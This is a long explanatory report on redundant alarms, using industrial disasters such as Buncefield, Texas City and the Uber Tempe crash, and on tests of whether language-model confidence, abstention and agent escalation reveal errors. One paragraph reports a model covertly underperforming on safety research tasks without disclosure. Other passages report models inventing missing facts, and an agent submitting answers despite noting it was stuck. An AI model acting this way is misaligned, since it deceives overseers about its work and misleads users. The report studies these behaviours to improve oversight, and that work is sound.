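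An angle-of-attack display not subject to the speed limit would have shown more than 40 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing stalls. The A330 did not show its pilots this angle directly, according to AVweb. The altimeter did show that the aircraft was falling fast. This was independent evidence of an emergency, but it did not identify the cause, and the crew had little time to work it out.

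The 60-knot rule has a counterpart in software that calculates a confidence score only when its inputs pass a validity check. If the check fails, a rule that escalates only low scores may let the decision through. The designer can avoid this by escalating every case without a valid score.

### Alarm software that fails, and alerts that come too late

An alarm system can also fail as a whole. On 14 August 2003, the control-room alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour, and the grid looked healthy from the alarm list. Power lines failed during that time. Neighbouring grid organisations, whose instruments did not depend on FirstEnergy's software, telephoned to report trouble, but the operators did not understand how serious it was. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million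 people in the United States and Canada. A regular test signal could have revealed the software failure, because operators would have noticed when it stopped arriving.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, including as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

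The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement among a language model's repeated answers. If they had triggered an alert, the operator might have had several seconds' warning, but she had been looking at her phone and might still not have reacted in time. While its own system was driving, Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, an independent protection that did not require the operator to notice anything.

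### What makes two alarms independent

At Buncefield, the second and third gauge alarms added almost no protection against a stuck gauge. Let s be the chance that the shared measurement is wrong in a way that hides the danger, and let a be the chance that one alarm fails for reasons of its own. If n alarms use the same measurement, and their own faults are independent, then:

chance that every alarm stays silent = s + (1 − s) × aⁿ

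Suppose the gauge fails 2% of the time (s) and each alarm connected to it fails independently 1% of the time (a). The chance of silence is about 3% with one alarm and about 2% with three, and adding more alarms cannot bring it below 2%. If the plant instead has one gauge alarm and a separate switch that fails 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, the chance that both stay silent is about 0.3%. The switch is much less reliable than the gauge, but it helps more than any number of extra gauge alarms because it measures the level in a different way.

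Under the EEMUA 191 standard, a company that relies on an operator's response to an alarm to reduce a risk more than tenfold must treat that alarm as safety-related and keep it independent of the ordinary control system. The alarm needs its own sensor as well as its own electronics, because an alarm on a separate circuit would still fail to sound if it relied on the same stuck gauge.

Separate sensors can fail for the same reason. At Texas City, the level transmitter, the dirty glass panel and the jammed alarm measured the level separately, but leaking isolation valves hindered repairs to all three because workers needed to close the valves before removing the instruments. Workers replaced the valves for the transmitter and the panel shortly before the startup, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter, and nobody cleaned the glass. At Buncefield, the same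 contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch. The calculation above is too optimistic if the same budget, schedule or misunderstanding can disable both devices.

An organisation also has to know that its second alarm works. If the switch in the example is permanently disabled, its failure rate is 100% and the chance that neither alarm sounds goes back to about 3%. At Texas City, a high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow also failed to sound. Its float had a hole in it, and the CSB found that the usual maintenance, clearing the connecting pipes with steam, would not have revealed the defect.

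### How often alarms succeed

Accident investigators can establish a sequence of events in great detail by recovering instrument records, testing the damaged equipment and interviewing the people involved. At Texas City, laboratory tests explained the false reading to within a percentage point. This evidence can show how a failure happens but not how common it is, because investigators study cases in which the protection failed. If an alarm sounds and an operator closes a valve before the tank overflows, there is usually no investigation.

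Some of the reports contain partial evidence about days without accidents. The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in three months before the night of the explosion. BP's records covered 19 startups of the Texas City tower over five years, and operators departed from the written procedure in most of them. These figures suggest that the same faults and shortcuts usually did no harm, which helps explain why people tolerated them. They do not give a success rate for the alarms, because nobody recorded how often an overflow would have happened without one. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) still treats process vessel overflows as a recurring failure but does not compare the number of overflows with the number that alarms prevented.

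Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. An investigator knows which of 275 alarms mattered and which gauge was wrong, while the operators had to consider that an alarm might be false or a drop in level normal, as was often the case. Investigators can therefore be more certain about how an instrument failed than about what an independent signal would have achieved. The Texas City operator could have calculated that the tower was filling, but nobody can know whether they would have believed the calculation over the screen. The Flight 447 crew received a correct stall warning for almost a minute and still did not recover.

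### From gauges to confidence scores

The three alarm levels at Buncefield resemble several thresholds on one confidence score. A wrong answer given with 98% confidence passes thresholds of 70%, 80% and 95%. Asking the same model again may not help. Reviewers can also make the Texas City operator's mistake of treating the lack of an alarm as independent confirmation. A missing warning flag supports an answer only to the extent that wrong answers usually get flagged.

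The comparison fits a system's overall performance less well. A stuck gauge gives no useful information until someone repairs it, whereas a model's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Models can sometimes also detect their own errors on a second look, as Gemma 3 did. An organisation has to measure how many errors confidence scores miss before it can decide how much other protection it needs.

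A confident AI error can also be harder to notice than a broken instrument. Buncefield's gauge showed a flat line during a delivery, a pattern that software could have recognised, but a wrong loan decision at 98% confidence may look exactly like hundreds of correct ones. In a plant, engineers can check a level with a second sensor or by adding up the flows. Some AI decisions allow a similar check, such as recalculating a total from the original invoices. For others, such as loan decisions, nobody can measure at the time whether the borrower will repay.

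A plant's high-level alarm sounds when a tank is dangerously full, however reliable the gauge is, whereas a confidence-based alarm sounds when an AI system's confidence in its answer is low. The closest industrial equivalent of a confidence-based alarm is a device's self-test, which never detects every possible fault. An AI system can assign a high confidence score to an answer that would cause great harm if it were wrong, so an organisation can escalate some decisions because of their consequences, such as every payment above a certain amount, whatever the score. Reviewers often have more time for these cases than a plant operator has to deal with a filling tank, because a payment can usually wait while someone checks it.

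## Tests of whether a language model's confidence reveals its errors

A language model's confidence partly indicates when it is wrong, and researchers can measure how well by asking it questions with known answers. Early results gave good reason to hope that a model could do much of the checking itself.

### Early evidence for self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models built at Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave the options closely matched how often those options were right. Larger models were generally better calibrated.

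For open-ended questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then read that answer and choose between "True" and "False". They used the probability it gave to "True" as the measure of its confidence. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. On questions with short answers, it judged an answer better when it could also see several of its other attempts.

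They also trained each model to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. For the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions after two kinds of training.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
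| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training a confidence signal on trivia improved it a great deal on arithmetic but only a little on stories. An organisation that tunes a signal on one kind of case therefore has to test it again on each new kind.

Replacing the last option in the multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. An alarm requires the model to recognise that all the given answers are wrong, which is harder than comparing them.

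### Semantic entropy

Agreement among repeated answers is hard to measure when the answers are whole sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question and used a language model to check whether one answer implied another. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The confidence signal is then the entropy of the groups:

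semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, which we can estimate as the share of the ten answers in that group. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the True-or-False method of Kadavath and colleagues and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested are now old, but semantic entropy is still a standard point of comparison. It can raise false alarms because of mistakes in grouping answers by meaning. In one example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put into different groups, so the model appeared uncertain about when a television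 service was launched.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. In their example, a model correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and gives a similar but wrong protein on another. They list three kinds of error the method does not address: misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward. In each case, a model may give the same wrong answer ten times, which makes the entropy zero.

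*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of an error that repeated sampling would expose and one that it could miss. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so at least five of the ten replies agreed on a wrong number.

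The AUROC of 0.79 covers errors of every kind, so arbitrary errors must have been common in the tests. But the researchers made such errors more likely by leaving out the background passages that came with some of the questions. With those passages, the models made too few mistakes to study. Someone who uses a model to answer questions about supplied documents may face a different mixture of errors.

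### Confidence before and after answering

Some recent results are better. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence, on questions about commercial contracts, supplying the relevant definition with each question. Jev's confidence distinguished its errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. That is useful, but a signal of about this quality still raised many false alarms in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

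Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models for their confidence twice per question. Before attempting a question, each model estimated its chance of solving it. After answering, it read its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The early estimate lets a company send hard questions elsewhere without first paying for an answer. The table gives the AUROC of both estimates.

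| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Local facts in Marathi | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Confidence estimates were usually better when the model solved the problem first. In maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates were no better than chance before it solved the problems and the best in the study afterwards. On logic puzzles, however, the average gap between the same model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 34 to 47 percentage points, which suggests that writing out its reasoning can make a model surer of a wrong conclusion. Kale limited each reply to 450 tokens, a few hundred words, which may have cut short the working on hard problems and affected the maths and logic figures.

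The last row comes from 201 questions that native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, wrote about events in the regional news. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 5 points at most, so the language itself was not the main difficulty. On the local questions, the gap after answering was 29 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 19 and 8 on English trivia. Kale notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways, so local knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Still, the models' confidence was least informative on the questions they probably knew least about, where a user would most want a warning.

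Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before solving and 76% after, while failures of reasoning had the lowest. Some difference in stated confidence was to be expected, because the annotators counted an answer as invented if the model stated the false facts confidently, and they counted open hedging as a sign of missing knowledge.

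### Familiar words with a local meaning

Wu and Xiao (November 2026) tested cases where a model lacks a fact and has little sign that it is missing. Their invented vocabularies contain familiar words with new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. The table covers 456 multiple-choice questions that models answered without seeing the definitions. Both AUROC columns are for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

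| Words | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar, redefined | 44% | 37% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Made up | 25% | 13% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Usual meaning | 15% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence detected some of the errors caused by made-up words, which are visibly strange, but it was no better than chance at detecting errors caused by ordinary-looking words that had been redefined.

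Across all 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's first answer was wrong 229 times. On 93 of those questions (41%), all ten new answers repeated the mistake. On another 61, all ten agreed on the right answer, so comparing them with the first answer would have revealed the error. A rule based only on agreement among the ten would have passed all 154 questions. Taking a majority vote left 62% of the original errors in place overall, and 65% of those on redefined words.

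The OpenAI models usually applied a definition correctly when the prompt supplied one. On 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed that meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time, so a missing definition is not the only problem for that model.

GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the distributor in the "Trademarks" contract had to report a similar name. That is the ordinary business reading, since a trademark owner would normally want to know about such a name. But the contract's definition changes the task from judging similarity to checking whether the name is on a list.

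Giving Jev definitions also made its confidence better at revealing its errors. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.87 on contracts and from 0.64 to 0.82 on the invented vocabularies, while its error rate on contracts fell from 32% to 11%. The definitions changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the errors that had been hard to detect may have disappeared. Either way, confidence was the weakest signal of error when the definition was missing. A company that looked up definitions only when confidence was low would therefore often skip the lookup in the cases that needed it.

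Wu and Xiao used a small Qwen2.5 model's uncertainty about each question to predict DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors. The AUROC was 0.81 for words in their usual sense but 0.54, close to chance, for redefined words. Models' errors also overlapped on questions about the jargon of Reddit communities, as they had on the invented vocabularies. On the Reddit questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shared 70% of GPT-6 Astra's errors, against the 30% expected if the errors were independent.

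A faulty answer key would also make models appear to fail together, because every model that gave the true answer would count as wrong. Confidence would look like a worse guide to errors, because confident correct answers would count as confident errors. Language models drafted these keys, and when two models checked 20 from each set, both supported 18 for the invented vocabularies but only 3 for Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, chosen mostly because the checking models had disagreed about them, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 left the count of 93 repeated errors unchanged, but most of the keys remain unreviewed. The results for the invented vocabularies therefore deserve much more weight than those for Reddit.

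### Confident errors about the law

Outdated law can mislead a model in a similar way, because far more has been written about the old rule than the new one. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 cases in Indian contract law to three publicly available services: ChatGPT, the search service Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Each had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Ten of the cases depended on 2018 amendments that made it much easier to have a court order a party to carry out a contract.

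The audit reports a high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the confidence score was 9 or 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. It depends on both how often a service was wrong and how confident it was when wrong, and the underlying counts show these separately.

| Service | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 | Wrong with a lower score |
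|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 0 |

If a law firm had sent a lawyer every verdict with a score below 9, the lawyer would have seen three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's. ChatGPT's low rate was therefore mostly due to its accuracy. Its average score of 9.4 was the highest of the three.

In one case, a buyer hired someone else to complete a transaction without first giving the seller written notice. The amended law requires at least 30 days' notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another case, the law was unsettled because the Supreme Court had withdrawn its earlier ruling on whether the amendments covered older contracts. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its answer a 10.

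The prompt probably raised the scores, because it instructed each service to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and deliver a definitive verdict, which leaves little room to express doubt. John and colleagues acknowledge this. The exact percentages could also easily change, since there were only 60 cases and a handful of errors per service.

The researchers also surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had come across at least one court case that an AI had made up. Students who had met several such cases rated their habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had met none rated theirs at 2.8. The researchers suggest that being caught out teaches people to check, but people who check more will also find more fakes. The students did not see the 60 verdicts, so the survey does not show whether they would have noticed the errors in them. Looking up a citation exposes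 an invented case but may not reveal that a later statute has overridden a real one.

### Confidence that depends on the model

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared the stated confidence of six newer models on a deliberately tricky task. Over hundreds of sessions with different wording and order, the models had to match three short answers about happiness to their writers' ages and sexes. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the 17-year-old's answer was the most formal.

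Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time in the basic version, with an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. Confidence was also a poor guide to which of a model's answers were right: its correlation with correctness was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. If all six models' answers had gone to a reviewer whenever confidence fell below 75%, the reviewer would have checked more than half of Claude Fable 5's answers, most of which were right, but would not have seen the great majority of DeepSeek V4's, most of which were wrong.

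The study uses only three texts, and Lee presents it as a case study. The texts contradict the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people, so the choice of texts almost guarantees that a model following the stereotype will be confidently wrong. The correlations provide little evidence of how these models would do on medical or legal questions, but they show that a threshold chosen for one model can fail badly on another.

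### Questions that have no answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain, which researchers call abstention. Unlike with a confidence score, the model makes the decision, so a user cannot adjust the threshold afterwards.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could answer definitely from the information given. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but leaves out her weight. The researchers made maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the facts that came before the question. They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model declined to answer, asked for more information or pointed out the problem.

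The results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and letting them reason longer generally made this worse. These reasoning models often made up the missing facts, and sometimes their written reasoning expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain when it can't.

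All the models in AbstentionBench are now old. The benchmark used another language model to score their answers, and that model agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Newer models may do better. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to guess the writers' ages in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text, while GPT-4o from 2024 never declined. DeepSeek V4 never declined either, so not all newer models do better.

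Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it averages 73 points and 27 errors. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

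Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of doubt, instead of adding a few separate tests for false statements. Deducting points for wrong answers would do this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The cost rule gives the same threshold when an error costs as much as four reviews. Their explanation that tests reward guessing fits the results on abstention, but better grading cannot help if nothing in the model indicates that a definition is missing.

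Even if the grading changes, the wording of a question might still cause errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal. When the same question began by asking whether the model knew the answer, it said it did not. On another question, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Additional training made its replies consistent in both examples.

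All of these tests assume that a model honestly reports its uncertainty, which may not always hold. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research tasks and did not disclose it. The finding concerns the quality of the work, not confidence scores, but a model that conceals poor work could also give it a high score. A confidence-based alarm would then not go off, even if the model could detect the problems.

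### Why the mix of errors matters

Confidence is most useful for catching errors that come from visible difficulty, such as a fact the model has only partly learned, a strange word, or a calculation that comes out differently each time. It is least useful when the wrong answer is the natural reading of all the information the model has, as when a word has been redefined or a law overridden. How well an alarm performs therefore depends on how common each kind of error is in an organisation's work, which a published AUROC does not show.

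Wu and Xiao's results show how much this can vary within one field. They wrote their contract questions to test the boundaries of defined terms. On two public sets of contract tasks, one of which asks a model to find particular clauses, adding definitions changed the scores by about one percentage point at most. A company that uses a model only to find clauses may rarely see the errors that confidence failed to reveal in the other tests, but it may see them often if it starts asking whether a particular product or name falls under a clause.

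In the 1,000-decision example, suppose that 75 of the 100 errors are arbitrary and 25 are stable, meaning that the model repeats them every time. The alarm catches 57 of the arbitrary errors and 3 of the stable ones, the usual 60. Now suppose the company takes on a new type of contract, and the proportions reverse to 25 arbitrary errors and 75 stable ones. If the alarm catches the same share of each, it finds 19 and 9, or 28 in all. Missed errors rise from 40 to 72.

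False alarms stay at 90, so total alarms fall from 150 to 118. The system would seem more reliable to a manager who watches only how many cases reach the reviewers.

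## Experiments on when language-model agents act or ask

A confidence score prevents errors only if a low score leads to a different action. In most of the tests so far, researchers applied the threshold to the model's score. An agent working on its own chooses at every step whether to act or ask a person, because sending an email or changing a file without asking is also a choice.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

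DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took their tasks from large records of people's decisions. Models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record, so predicting that a lender would approve a loan was right if the lender had approved it, even if the borrower later defaulted.

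In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most cases came with a hint from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a few features. For example, a hint might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the hints showed every model how reliable the obvious prediction was, the researchers could compare how cautious the models were at the same level of accuracy.

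For each model, the researchers plotted the share of cases it escalated against the accuracy stated in the hint and fitted a straight line. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation is the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano, 91% | mini, 53% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 56% | 397B, 81% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick, 92% | 3.3 70B, above 100% |
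| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B, above 100% | Small 24B, 85% |

Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% fits an error that costs about as much as two reviews, and a threshold of 91% fits one that costs about as much as eleven. A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even for a hint that is always right. These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could send its reviewers far more cases without changing its instructions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The thresholds are approximate because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

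The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, they took its estimate to be the accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with a hint. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). These estimates are inferred from behaviour, and the count includes overestimates of any size.

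GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, yet was among the models most inclined to escalate.

### Teaching a model the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to get two models to use a 75% threshold, which is correct when an error costs four times as much as a review. They added a sentence stating this cost ratio, gave the model more room to reason before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model's choices matched the cost rule.

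| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without a cost ratio are a weak test of judgment, since the model had no information about which threshold the researchers wanted. Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the ratio unless it could also reason. Reasoning without the ratio made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with the ratio alone, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning. The score counts all wrong choices equally, although acting at 74% accuracy costs only 4% more than a review and acting at 50% accuracy costs twice as much as a review.

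Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is greater than 1, the cost of one review. The training examples used cost ratios from 2 to 50 and left out the film task. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases on every task, including the film task.

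Without the hint, the model made the right choice only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. An invented 80% leads the model to act at a cost ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and to escalate at a ratio of 50, where the threshold is 98%. Both choices are nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the invented 80% leads the model to act even when its true accuracy is 60%. At that ratio, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

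Training had taught the model the decision rule but had not given it the information the rule needs. A company could supply that information by using its own records to measure how often the system was right on similar cases. But this rate is the same for every case in a group, so it cannot show which ones the system will get wrong.

### How errors add up over a long task

Each of these tasks is a single decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. Suppose a task has three steps, and the agent has a 75% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent and are not corrected later, the agent has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, chance of getting all three right. An alarm that goes off only when a step's chance of being right is below 75% would never go off, although the task will probably fail. To have a 75% chance of getting every step right,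 the agent needs to be about 91% accurate on each step of a three-step task and about 97% accurate on each step of a ten-step task.

Real steps are not independent. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a confident mistake can produce a misleading result from a tool, which then makes the agent look more certain at the next step. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file will find plenty of clear information in it. Mao proposes carrying confidence forward from step to step and reducing it when a tool returns something unexpected:

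new confidence = δ × confidence in this step + (1 − δ) × previous confidence × γ

The weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and γ reflects how likely the model had rated the kind of result it received, such as a success or an error message. If δ is 0.4, the previous confidence is 0.8 and the current confidence is 0.9, the score is 0.79 after an expected result (γ = 0.9) and 0.38 after a surprising one (γ = 0.05). Mao's preliminary results come from reasoning problems. The method can also miss errors, because a search that returns the wrong customer's file still counts as successful and would not lower the score.

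### Stopping partway through an answer

If confidence changes as the work goes on, each step may be a reason to stop. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a problem of when to give up on a weaker model. The method hands the work to a stronger model, not to a person:

1. Run the weaker model on problems with known answers and record a signal at every token, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
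2. Learn how common each reading is in answers that turn out right and in answers that turn out wrong.
3. On a new problem, start from the weaker model's usual success rate.
4. After each token, multiply the odds of success by the ratio of those two frequencies.
5. If the resulting probability is below the threshold for that point, stop and give the stronger model the problem with a text summary of the work so far. Otherwise, continue.

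For example, a success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. A reading that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%. Another such reading lowers the probability to 27%.

The simplest threshold compares handing over now with finishing the answer:

threshold = s − c/C + n × k/C

Here s is the stronger model's chance of being right, c is the cost of the handover, C is the cost of an error, n is the number of tokens left and k is the cost of each token. At the last token, the formula reduces to the cost rule for a reviewer who makes mistakes. In Shaikh's simulation, s is 0.9, c is 0.15, C is 1, k is 0.002 and an answer has 40 tokens, so the threshold is almost 83% after the first token and 75% at the end. Because the weaker model starts at 60%, under this rule it handed over 62% of problems after a single token.

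A better policy considers that generating one more token takes little compute and may show whether a handover is needed. Shaikh calculates this policy backwards from the last token, comparing an immediate handover with the expected result of waiting. The resulting threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the final token, where it jumps to 75%. This policy got 96.0% of simulated problems right and handed over 40% of them, at a lower cost than the simple rule, which got 93.4% right. It also beat the stronger model, which got 90% right, but only because the simulation treats that model as equally reliable on easy and hard problems.

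Confident errors weakened the method, and the harm would be hard to notice. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failures the signals of successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the method handed over 37% of problems instead of 47%.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two small Qwen2.5-Coder models, but used one constant threshold and so did not test the look-ahead calculation. The weaker model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the stronger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the system handed 37% of tasks to the stronger model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the weaker model alone. Waiting for each answer to finish before choosing where to send it gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the weaker model alone. Token counts understate the computing both methods use, because the stronger model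 is larger and takes more computing per token.

Early stopping also relied on weaker evidence, because the AUROC of the running probability was 0.51 at the start, no better than guessing, and reached 0.76 only at the end. Even a perfect alarm could have raised accuracy only to 83.3%, because the stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one failed.

These savings would matter little if the helper were a person, because a person's time costs far more than a few hundred tokens. But a person may have information that neither model has, such as what the user wanted.

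### Whether agents ask about missing instructions

To test when agents act and when they ask, several groups have removed information from tasks that the agents can otherwise do. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps. One task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person for help. This was a language model that answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

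| Model | Database, all information | Database, has to ask | Software, all information | Software, has to ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The researchers chose gaps that nobody could guess, so an agent that did not ask was almost certain to fail. The drops are therefore larger than they would be in ordinary work. Each additional gap also raises the chance of failure, as each additional step does. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, if the gaps were independent, an agent would resolve all four gaps in a task on a single attempt only about 14% of the time.

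The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the database gaps and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59%, but about two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better confidence signal would not fix that last problem, because the model had already expressed doubt and still did not ask a question.

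Vague instructions can be worse than missing ones. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of information from longer tasks and found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, while a complete omission could be easier to notice. Their results on a tool-use benchmark also suggest that larger gaps are easier to notice. When they could ask the user, four of five models solved more tasks with two pieces of information missing than with one. The comparison is loose, though, because the two sets contained different tasks.

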